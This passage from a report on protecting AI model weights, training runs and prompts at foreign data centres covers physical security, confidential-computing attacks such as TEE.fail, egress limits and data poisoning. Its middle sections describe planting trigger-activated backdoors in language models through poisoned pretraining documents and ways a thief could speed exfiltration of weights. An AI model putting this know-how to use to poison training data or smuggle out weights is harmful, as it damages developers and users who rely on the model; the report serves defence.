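China's ambassador to the African Union, Kuang Weilin, called Le Monde's story "preposterous and absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The African Union also dismissed it, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Le Monde's sources were anonymous, so the report remains contested. The African Union's denial is weaker evidence than it might seem, because it had good reason not to embarrass the government that had paid for its building.

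The case is unproven, but it is still a reason to be careful about who installs a building's network. An AI company that moves into a finished data hall in Abu Dhabi should install its own cables and switches, even if the landlord's are already in place and free to use.

The reported method of discovery, noticing a peak in traffic at night, would work badly for an AI service because customers in many time zones keep its connection busy all night. A two-hour transfer each night at 100 megabits per second would move 90 gigabytes, enough to take a terabyte of weights in about 11 nights. The company can instead compare the amount of data leaving the hall with the number and length of the answers its model has given. If the model produced 200 gigabytes of answers in a day and 290 gigabytes left the hall, the company should find out what the other 90 gigabytes were.

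### Neighbours and contractors

An intruder may be able to rent space in a data centre instead of building it or breaking in. Shah and Feldman write that colocation, where companies rent space in a shared building, accounts for more than 90% of public data centres worldwide and about a fifth of global computing capacity. An American company could be running its best model in the rack next to that of a Chinese tenant subject to China's intelligence laws. Landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are, and space is so scarce that companies take whatever is available.

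Shah and Feldman argue that tenants have the opportunity to steal a neighbour's weights, though they cite no case of it. The opportunity is real, because a tenant has a badge and reasons to be in the building at night and to bring in equipment. The contractors who swap servers have the same advantages and may work for several tenants in one week.

Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe three ways an outsider could reach weights on rented hardware: through another customer's computer on the same management network, through another customer's accelerator on the same fast connections between chips, or through something a person attaches to the machine itself. They cite an earlier experiment in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly from the data passing between a server's processor and its accelerator. They consider models in service more exposed than models in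 training because finished weights stay unchanged in memory for long periods, so an attacker can look at them repeatedly.

A company can remove the first two dangers by renting the whole hall, or at least by sharing no network or accelerator connections. The third remains as long as other people can reach the racks. The AI Diffusion rule would have required companies to keep weights on servers separate from other companies' data, but it was repealed, so companies now have to secure that separation through the lease. The company should ask for a list of the other tenants, notice before a new one moves in, and the right to leave if it objects to the newcomer. It should also employ its own technicians. A locked cage inside a shared hall is cheaper than a separate room, but neighbours can still see when people come and go, and often which equipment they bring.

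### What the SL5 draft asks of buildings and staff

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues bases its building rules on those for rooms where American officials handle intelligence secrets. Any machine with a network path to the protected models must stand in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals, and windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Equipment smooths the power supply so that nobody can learn anything from fluctuations on the line. All connections must be wired. The racks that process the weights need a further layer of shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. This shielding would probably have blocked the signals from the bugged typewriters in Moscow, which transmitted to a listening post by radio.

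People enter through a small vestibule with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Sensors cover the entrances and the interior, and guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked away, or within 5 if it isn't. At a foreign site, the company should check who those guards are, because if the landlord or the local police respond, the people it most wants to keep out will enter whenever an alarm goes off.

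The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them have to be present. Everyone else, including the chip supplier's engineers, leaves a record of what they did and needs a continuous escort, so more maintenance requires more escorts. Keeping two top-level staff in the hall day and night takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine employees on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays or illness.

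Applicants for every level fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the American government's form for security clearances. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews applicants and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting can be good enough against the strongest states, because a company cannot consult intelligence files. They also leave open how to screen staff in foreign offices and people who are not American citizens.

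That gap is serious for a hall in Abu Dhabi because an Emirati applicant's police and financial records are held in the UAE, so the company would rely on the host government to vouch for its own citizen. The company could send Americans instead, but they would need Emirati visas and live under Emirati law, which gives the host some influence over them too. A mixed team is probably better, as long as the two people in the room at any time are citizens of different countries.

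The company's chief security officer or site manager approves the finished site, and the draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. A company that wants better evidence could hire outsiders to try to get in.

Thick walls and careful vetting do not protect model weights from police with a warrant. The weights then have to be useless to anyone who takes the machines, and ensuring this is one purpose of confidential computing.

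### How confidential computing works

The method lets a company send its weights to a machine that someone else controls and release the key only if the machine passes a test. For the hall in Abu Dhabi, it would work roughly like this:

1. When the manufacturer makes a processor, it puts a secret inside that ordinary software cannot read. It also issues a certificate for a signing key based on that secret.
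2. The company sends its weights to Abu Dhabi in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key on a server in the United States.
3. A machine in the hall starts the company's software in a protected region of memory. The processor records a digital fingerprint of the software and encrypts what it writes to that region, so the machine's administrator sees only scrambled data.
4. The American server sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report that contains the number, the fingerprint and details of its own version. This report is the attestation.
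5. The American server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved software. The random number shows that the report is new.
6. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected region. The software there decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.

Nvidia's recent accelerators partly extend this protection to AI models. According to Jain and colleagues, the connection between processor and accelerator is encrypted, but the weights are unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, where the chip controls which programs may read them. Encrypting that memory would slow the model too much, since it reads the weights constantly. Thiergart and colleagues add that Nvidia's protection depends on the protected region in the ordinary processor. SL5 would require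 an accelerator that can protect itself even if the rest of the server is hostile, and they found that current products do not meet this requirement.

Confidential computing already stops a landlord's administrator from simply copying the weights, and a thief who unplugs and takes a server gets encrypted files without the key. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society to rank possible measures in *AI Security Priorities*. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. But Jain and colleagues write that confidential computing adds a delay of about 10 to 20%, and that most models in service run without it.

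### What researchers broke in 2025

In autumn 2025, two academic groups published three attacks on the processors that this method relies on. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then, with a colleague from industry, TEE.fail. All three used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SGX and TDX in the table are Intel's versions of confidential computing, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

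| Attack | What the researchers tested | Cost of equipment | What they exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, older servers | Under €50 | Data in protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, older servers | Under $1,000 | The key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, newer servers | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys in AMD's protected memory |

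The attacks work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text, so an observer who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise repetitions. Intel's earlier version for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Intel gave up some security to protect that much memory, which large AI models need.

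TEE.fail matters most for AI. Chuang and colleagues took an attestation key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trustworthy, and could then sign false reports on any computer. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI software without protection while appearing to run it securely. In the Abu Dhabi example, the American server would have approved the false report and sent the key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The researchers did not read weights out of an accelerator's memory, which this attack does not require.

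The low cost was surprising because earlier work had put the equipment at about $170,000. The attacks were also fast. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap obtained the key within 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum for the Ethereum blockchain, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

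An attack would be harder in a real data hall than in a laboratory. The attacker has to reach the server and fit the device, and normally has to switch the machine off first, which a watchful owner would notice. Chuang and colleagues also controlled the server's operating system. A landlord with physical access but no administrator access would have to break into the software as well.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of TEE.fail being used outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven warned that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The university said an attacker could get the necessary access through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance.

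The manufacturers did not dispute the results. Intel said in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that its products were still not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no countermeasures. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

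Intel and AMD designed their confidential computing products for data centres whose owners guard the hardware. But many customers buy these products so that they do not have to trust the owner. An American company renting a data hall in the UAE is one such customer, and it should not treat a valid attestation as proof that nobody has touched the machine.

### Proving who manages a machine

The hardware has not been repaired since, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for a repair unrealistic. Customers have instead begun to check where a machine is and who looks after it. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services now accept only machines in known data centres, or only processors on an approved list.

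Such a list blocks the easiest form of the attack, in which a thief buys a server of the same type, extracts its attestation key in his own workshop, and asks the American server for the weights without ever going to Abu Dhabi. The manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to one processor, so the American server would refuse the request because the thief's processor is not on the list.

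AMD offers registered cloud companies a key that identifies them as a machine's operator. Intel has proposed certificates in which a machine's owner signs the machine's unique number. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, designed a similar certificate that covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors and lets any organisation vouch for its own machines. Checking the certificate took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel machines, which is negligible for a server that starts once and runs for weeks.

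The AI company should sign each server's certificate itself, after its own employees have installed and sealed the server, because a certificate from the landlord would prove only that the server is in a building where the landlord's staff can reach it. The company should cancel the certificate as soon as the server leaves the room or someone breaks its seal.

Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the machines on the list, but a host state may be able to, with or without the landlord's help. Confidential computing therefore cannot replace guards and locked doors abroad, and chips that offer attestation do not make up for the weaker physical security of a cheaper hall. Used together, guards keep devices out of the servers, and encrypted memory keeps administrators and remote intruders away from the weights.

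Jain and colleagues propose software that would add a further obstacle without new hardware. It scatters the weights across the accelerator's memory, so someone who copies the raw contents gets pieces in an unknown order. They aim to make theft harder, not impossible, and an intruder who controls the software that runs the model could still find the right order.

### Isolated storage and egress limits

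If an intruder gets past all of this, the size of the weights can still prevent a theft. The SL5 draft puts every system that reads the weights in an isolated network called a Weight Enclave. Only tested and signed programs run there, and nobody can write and run code on the spot. Requests enter and answers leave through a controlled boundary, where hardware limits the rate of outgoing data so that copying the weights would take a long time. Because the limit is in hardware, an intruder who takes over the servers cannot raise it, and it works even if nobody has noticed the intruder. It applies only to outgoing data, so the company can still load a new model quickly.

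Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how low the limit should be, but a company can work it out from the size of its model. The time a theft takes, in seconds, is the model's size in bits divided by the limit in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows how many 4-kilobyte text answers the same connection could carry.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send 1 terabyte | Text answers per hour |
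|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds | 45 billion |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 112,000 |

A fast modern connection offers no protection, because a thief can send the weights out before anyone can read an alarm. But a text service that sends 100,000 answers an hour could run on the slowest of the three connections. The draft suggests ways to limit traffic, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer before it leaves the enclave.

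The method fails for services whose legitimate output is large. If a model makes 100,000 ten-megabyte video clips an hour, a terabyte leaves the hall every hour. A company that offers both text and video could run the two models behind separate limits, so that a thief could not hide the text model's weights in the video traffic.

The table also assumes that the thief sends one full copy through a single connection that no one else is using. To stay hidden, he would have to leave room for customers. If he used only a tenth of a 1-megabit connection, the theft would take about two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

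The 93-day estimate also leaves out ways the thief could finish sooner. He can compress the weights by storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the time to 23 days. The compressed model usually still works, though somewhat less well. If he already has an earlier version of the model, or if the company built it on one that anyone can download, he may need to take only the differences, which may be much smaller than the whole file. And if ten halls hold the same weights, he can take a tenth from each and finish in about nine days. A company that opens more sites should therefore lower the limit at each one or accept weaker protection.

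This calculation doesn't cover data carried out of the building. Someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive in ten minutes has moved data at about 13 gigabits per second. The company should therefore encrypt the storage, keep the keys elsewhere, and have staff count the drives and search people on the way out. Suppliers often want broken drives back under warranty, but the company should destroy them in the data hall and pay for new ones.

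Encryption keys are the hardest thing to protect with egress limits because they are so small. The device in the Moscow typewriters reduced each character to four bits, so a typist working at 60 words a minute produced about 20 bits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 12,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds. A thief who had copied the encrypted weights at the airport could then decrypt them. No practical egress limit can stop a leak that small. The draft instead requires accelerators to keep their keys in a separate part of the chip that the rest of the server cannot read, and the shielding and the ban on wireless devices block some of the routes through which a key could leak.

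### One copy or a steady stream

The bugged typewriters were valuable to the Soviet Union because they supplied new documents every day for eight years. If the NSA had found the bugs after four years, it would have prevented about half of the loss. A thief of model weights, by contrast, needs only one complete copy. Once the transfer ends, discovering the theft does not recover that copy, but discovering it even a day earlier may leave the thief with an incomplete file that does not run.

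The two kinds of spying therefore call for different inspection schedules. A yearly search of the building would limit a hidden microphone to a year of conversations, but it would be almost useless against a theft that takes 23 days. The egress limit determines how long the company has to notice the theft, so the company should check outgoing traffic many times within that period. Daily checks would give it about 20 chances to catch the thief.

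A host state needs only one copy of the weights, which also changes what it might be willing to risk. A government that taps a cable has reason to keep quiet about it, but one that wants the weights could take them openly, perhaps during a political crisis in which it expects the American company to leave anyway. Ten years of good behaviour would then be a poor guide to what it will do.

The company can prepare for a seizure by having the machines in Abu Dhabi request permission from the American server every few hours. If permission does not arrive, they erase the weights and the key from memory. This would work more reliably against a slow seizure than a fast one, since soldiers who already control the hall might have several hours with running machines before the next request. A damaged cable could also stop the machines, as with chip licences. A shorter interval gives better protection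 but causes more false alarms, so the company should set up a second route for the permission signal, such as a satellite link, before choosing the interval.

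## Protecting training runs from copying and tampering

A company that only serves a finished model in Abu Dhabi can load the weights once and then restrict what leaves the data center. Training a model there requires moving far more data. Training data and code arrive for weeks or months, thousands of chips exchange results every few seconds, and the machines regularly save copies of the unfinished model. An intruder may want to copy any of this, or change it so that the finished model behaves in ways its owner didn't intend.

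### The steps of a training run

The training data arrives first. A large text collection fills tens of terabytes, much of it from the public web. A spy gains little by copying the public pages, which he can download himself. The company's own additions are worth more, and so is its recipe for mixing sources, which reveals what it has found to work. Anyone can try to corrupt the data long before it reaches the data hall by publishing a web page and waiting for the company to collect it. Someone with access to the storage in Abu Dhabi could also add documents after the company has screened the rest.

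The machines then load the training code and its settings, which contain much of the company's know-how and fit on a memory stick. One altered line could skip a safety step or add examples to the data. As with Juniper's firewalls, signing the code doesn't help if the review beforehand misses the change. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep untested experiments, including those written by AI models, on confined machines away from the weights.

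During training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes a different batch of text, and calculates how every weight should change to predict that text better. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply the result to every copy before the next step. A spy who already has one version of the model can use recorded updates to keep it current. A saboteur who controls one group can influence all the others, because the average includes that group's gradients.

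The machines periodically save a checkpoint, an intermediate version of the model from which training can resume after a failure. A late checkpoint is worth almost as much as the finished model. It usually also contains the running averages that guide the next training steps, so a thief could continue the training. A saboteur could alter a checkpoint and wait for the company to restart from it. The wait might be short. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips.

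### Few precedents for sabotage

Most of the documented interception operations copied information without changing it, as Room 40 did with Zimmermann's telegram. When intruders altered systems, as in the Athens exchanges and Juniper's firewalls, the changes let them listen. GCHQ came closer to tampering with traffic when it redirected the browsers of Belgacom's engineers, but it did so to gain access.

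Stuxnet, the best-known case of sabotage, comes from outside telecommunications. The program, which security companies analysed in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and hid the changes from the operators. The forensic evidence of how it worked is strong. Journalists citing unnamed officials attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally acknowledged it.

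The history of interception is still useful for judging who could get in to tamper with a training run, since an intruder who can install software to copy data can often install software to change it. It is a poor guide to how often tampering happens, because successful sabotage can pass for an accident and some cases may therefore be unknown. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as their most important priority, but this ranking reflects their level of concern and doesn't measure how often such attacks occur.

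A spy can record encrypted traffic and wait years for a way to read it, but a saboteur has to forge a message while the training run is still going. If the encryption on a link is sound and rejects altered messages, a saboteur will probably do better to work from inside a building or tamper with the training data.

### Poisoned training data

AI researchers have supplied some of the missing evidence by sabotaging their own models. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest such experiment up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.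 Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained every combination three times, making 72 models.

A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger collection helps the attacker because it offers more places to plant them. The 250 documents total roughly 2 megabytes, and an egress limit would not keep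 them out because it restricts only outgoing data.

Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to a saboteur. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this response. Their largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

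A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous hidden behaviour, in which the model issues a command of the attacker's choice. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts containing one type of trigger, and on about 10% of those containing another. For the smallest model, the figures were 13% and 2%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and their scores on tests of general ability did not differ meaningfully from a clean model's.

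The behaviour thus survived the later training, but planting it took far more material. The researchers equate 0.1% of their data with about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the less effective trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. The well-known figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of sabotage. Larger models were easier to poison in this experiment, but Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether that continues beyond 4 billion parameters.

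A saboteur could also try to make a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of models' training data and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed Cε^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They proved that if the training objective responds smoothly to corruption, a should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. They proposed that rare examples carry much of the useful information, which would give an exponent below 2 and make small amounts of poison more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. A company can detect this kind of damage in its ordinary training measurements, but a hidden trigger can leave those measurements unchanged.

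Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing some or all of what the software flags. The company also records which version of the detector checked each item, so that it can rescreen old data when detection improves. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are inadequate against a sophisticated attacker.

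Poisoned documents are hard to find partly because there is so much text to check. If a collection holds 260 million documents and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewing those 2.6 million documents at a minute each would take about 43,000 hours. But the detector doesn't have to be perfect. Removing 150 of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, too few to work in the gibberish experiment. An attacker who expected this could plant 2,500, and the detector would then have to catch 96% of them to leave only 100.

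A poisoned web page can affect a model trained in Virginia as easily as one trained in Abu Dhabi. Training abroad adds the danger that someone at the foreign site changes the data after screening. The company should screen the data at home and freeze the dataset before sending it.

### Training spread over several sites

Chips that exchange gradients at every step need extremely fast connections, so companies have usually trained a model at one site. They may want to use several sites when no single one has enough power, or when chips elsewhere are idle. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train alone for many steps before exchanging updates with the others.

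*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which a slow or broken site does not hold up the rest. It divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, so exchanging the whole model takes 24 steps. In tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, the results were comparable to those of ordinary training. Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on the company's site. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

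The method makes the traffic much easier to carry but hardly protects the model. At 0.84 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about two hours and 40 minutes to transfer. A bandwidth cap low enough to make stealing a terabyte take 93 days would also stop the training.

The location of the program that combines the sites' work affects what a spy could collect. Sites send the program pieces of their current weights, and it returns updated pieces. If it runs at another site, these pieces cross the long link, and anyone who could decrypt that link for 24 steps would have a complete model. If each site runs its own part of the program, the long link may carry only differences in the weights, and a spy would need a full copy of the model to start from. Even then, a site that returns after a long failure fetches the current model from another site, so a damaged cable could lead to a transfer containing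 the full copy the spy needs.

There may be little room to shrink the traffic further. Douillard and colleagues could store each number in an update in 4 bits instead of 16, but 1 or 2 bits made the model unacceptably worse. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that a small language model tolerated 1 bit early in training, while a much smaller network trained to completion needed about 5. DiLoCo's periodic exchanges are still heavy and easily disrupted by slow machines, according to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. That paper describes a looser form of exchange, tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

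Reddy's simulation also suggests that a brief cable fault need not ruin a training run, since the smaller network lost little when each site missed 2% of the exchanges. But in the language model, an error rate of one per million bits ended training when the errors hit the numbers that set the scale of the others. Encryption that rejects altered messages would stop someone with access to the cable from causing such errors, but not someone with access to a participating machine.

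### The SL5 draft's single-facility rule

The SL5 draft confines each isolated network that holds weights to one facility. It also requires large transfers, including training updates, to go by encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites "may prove infeasible under this constraint".

They suggest one speculative way around it for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Sites could work separately and exchange updates once a day on drives carried by courier. The volume would be manageable, since 0.84 gigabits per second adds up to about 9 terabytes a day. The delay is the harder problem. If a training step takes ten seconds, the sites would run 8,640 steps between exchanges, 360 times as many as in Google's experiments, and their copies of the model might drift too far apart to combine well.

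Even if the method works, the rule requires somebody to carry drives between every pair of sites that exchange updates, or from each site to a central one. It also offers little protection against sabotage at one of the sites, since the drive would carry the corrupted update along with the sound ones. Thiergart and colleagues may relax the rule if they conclude that encryption can secure a long link.

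### One site or several

| Arrangement | What travels between sites | Who might reach a full copy | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Incoming data and code; the finished model, by drive | Anyone who gets into that building | The newest models |
| Several sites in one country | Frequent updates, and sometimes the whole model | Anyone who gets into the weakest site | Runs too large for one site's power supply |
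| Sites across borders | The same, often through landing stations | Also each host government | Models whose weights all the hosts may have |

A company should train its newest model at one site for as long as that site has enough power. If it needs more power, using several sites in one country at least keeps the traffic away from foreign landing stations and under one legal system. The links between those sites still need protection, as Google and Yahoo learned from MUSCULAR. If the Emirati authorities do spread Stargate UAE over smaller sites, a company training there would have to connect them or accept a smaller run.

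Borrowing idle chips can also shorten training. In an experiment by Douillard and colleagues that simulated a daily cycle of spare capacity, temporarily quadrupling the computing power cut training time by 38% without changing the total computation. But every site that lends chips receives a full copy of the model, and nobody can vet a building and its staff in the hours before its chips become free.

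A company that wants foreign sites to contribute to training can give them work that does not need its newest weights. For example, a data center in Abu Dhabi could use a freely available model to write practice problems and send them back to the company for training. The company would have to screen those problems like any other outside data.

### How tampering might show

A checksum is the easiest test to run. The company calculates one for each file after screening it, stores it at home, and has the machines abroad calculate it again before they load the file. A separate computer should compare the two, since an intruder may falsify the result on a machine he controls, as the intruder in Athens may have done. A file that was poisoned before the company calculated its checksum will still pass.

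The company can also repeat part of the run at home. It retrains from one checkpoint with the same data and code, then compares the result with the next checkpoint from Abu Dhabi. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers such repeats as a way for governments to check each other's training. That would require a data centre both sides trust, which the paper calls "a tall order". A company checking its own foreign site can use a data centre it already controls.

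Suppose a training run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the company repeats 100 of them, chosen at random, using a tenth of the original computation. If a saboteur altered 20 stretches, the company has about an 88% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the saboteur altered only one, the chance is 10%.

A repeated training run may not match the original exactly, even if nobody has tampered with either, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Training across sites makes this worse, since updates arrive in an unpredictable order. Douillard and colleagues record that order so that they can replay a run exactly. A company using the record as evidence should keep it where staff at the training site cannot edit it. A match does not rule out poisoned data, because a repeat that uses the same data will produce the same poisoned model.

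Comparing updates from different sites may not reveal a malicious one. Each site normally trains on different text, and Douillard and colleagues found that the sites' updates pointed in almost unrelated directions even when nothing was wrong. Their method also gives more weight to a site that reports having processed more data, so the company should verify that figure independently. Two sites given the same text and starting point should produce nearly the same update, but the company then pays for that work twice, and the updates will still match if the text itself is poisoned.

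Old checkpoints limit the damage when a test detects tampering. If the company learns on day 90 that someone altered the code on day 60, it can restart from the day 59 checkpoint and lose a month instead of the whole run. With poisoned data, it may not know which documents were responsible or when the model first trained on them, so it may not know which checkpoint is safe. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving it no more access to the computer than it needs, precautions that work even if nobody finds the documents.

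## Protecting users' prompts and answers

A company can secure its model's weights inside one building, but users' prompts have to travel to wherever the model runs, and the machine there has to read them. Long before chatbots, the Canadian company Research In Motion (RIM) ran a similar service for its BlackBerry phones, which encrypted messages and sent them through RIM's own centres, the main one in Canada. Several governments objected that they could not read what people in their territory were writing.

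### BlackBerry in the Gulf and India

In July 2009 the Emirati operator Etisalat, which is majority-owned by the state, sent text messages telling its more than 145,000 BlackBerry customers to install an update. Some who installed it found that their batteries drained quickly, and hundreds complained. RIM, the maker of BlackBerry, said the update was a surveillance program from SS8, a Californian maker of interception systems, and could give outsiders access to private information on the phone. Etisalat called it an upgrade for the 3G network, but RIM knew of no network problem that required one. It was unclear who had ordered the update or whether anyone had taken data, according to Associated Press' *BlackBerry maker* (2009). The program ran on the phone, where messages are readable, so encryption on the network would not have stopped it.

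A year later the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry email, messaging and web browsing from 11 October 2010. The regulator complained that BlackBerry data was "immediately exported off-shore" to a foreign company, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Some Blackberry Services In UAE and Saudi Arabia To Be Cut*. The regulator said no other data service in the country worked this way. The Express Tribune reported that the government wanted RIM to put servers in the UAE, which would give it the access it believed the United States and Russia already had.

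Saudi Arabia briefly suspended BlackBerry's messaging service that August. An anonymous Saudi official said RIM had agreed to place a server in the kingdom and that the government could then monitor messages, according to CBS News' *Saudis, BlackBerry Makers Reach Deal*. A named regulator spoke only of RIM's "intention" to place a server there, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Deal to avert BlackBerry ban could set precedent*.

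The UAE dropped its planned ban three days before the deadline and said BlackBerry now complied with its rules. Associated Press (2010) could not establish what, if anything, RIM had conceded. In *UAE to Ban BlackBerrys* (2010), the security expert Bruce Schneier had asked what RIM's undisclosed deals with other governments involved. RIM might have let them tap local servers, sent traffic back to them from abroad, or only promised to hand over data on request. A customer cannot tell these arrangements apart, because the phone works the same way in each case.

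India's settlement is much better documented. In January 2011 RIM gave Indian operators a way to intercept its consumer messaging and email, according to PTI's *RIM solution for message, internet, email services* (2011). RIM also opened a small facility in Mumbai. Investigators submitted a suspect's name, and RIM returned that person's decoded messages if it was satisfied the request was legal, according to Benton Institute's *RIM Facility Helps India in Surveillance Efforts*.

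India's telecom department tested the BlackBerry interception system in Mumbai in July and December 2012, according to leaked papers excerpted in *India's BlackBerry Snooping* (Gallagher, 2013). RIM had loaded the system with identifying codes only for phones shipped to India, citing other countries' privacy laws. Indian officials proposed negotiating for the codes of every BlackBerry in the world and taking possession of RIM's equipment in Mumbai. In July 2013, another internal document described the system as ready for use, according to The Next Web's *After a lengthy battle, BlackBerry will finally let the Indian government monitor* (2013).

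RIM never extended this access to its enterprise service, in which each corporate customer created its own encryption key. RIM said it had no copies of these keys, so moving its servers to India would not help the government read anything (Singh, in *We don’t have ‘master key’ to access encrypted data*). The leaked papers fit this claim, because for enterprise mail the officials asked for the customer's own server and its internet address, which suggests they expected to get the messages there. According to The National's *UAE telecoms regulator issues new restrictions on BlackBerry*, the UAE instead restricted the enterprise service in 2011 to organisations with a trade licence and at least 20 accounts, leaving individuals and small firms with the consumer version.

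### Where a prompt becomes readable

The company behind an ordinary AI service can read what its users send, as RIM could with BlackBerry's consumer service, so a government can demand that data. RIM could argue that server location made no difference to its enterprise customers, but an AI company cannot say this about prompts. If the lawyer in Mumbai uses a model in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati authorities can order somebody at the site to produce her contract, or try to take it themselves, and the Indian authorities can do the same if the model runs in Mumbai. Confidential computing makes the prompt harder to take, but it is weak against someone who can reach the hardware.

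The closest AI equivalent of the enterprise service is a model the customer runs on its own machines. A law firm could do this with a model whose weights anyone can download. The firm then has to guard the machines, and officials who want its prompts will go to the firm.

Governments can ask for local servers for opposite reasons. OpenNet Initiative's *Saudis Lift BlackBerry Ban* (2010) reports that in 2010 the Gulf states wanted to be able to read messages, and that critics thought they also wanted to police political speech. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from their German app stores because it unlawfully sent users' data to China. That request was meant to keep a foreign state away from users' data. An AI company should ask who would be allowed to read the data under a proposed rule, because a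 requirement to keep data in the country could serve either aim.

It should also be exact about what it offers in return. In November 2025 OpenAI began letting business customers store their data in the UAE, India and several other places. But a service can store a conversation in one country and send each prompt to a model in another. A customer who cares about location needs to know where the front end decrypts the prompt, where the model runs and where the service keeps its logs.

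### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides the text of a message but not its size. With the methods most websites use, the encrypted text is longer than the original by a fixed amount.

This matters more for chatbots than for most websites because a model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready so that the user can start reading. An eavesdropper then sees a series of small packets whose sizes vary with the lengths of the tokens.

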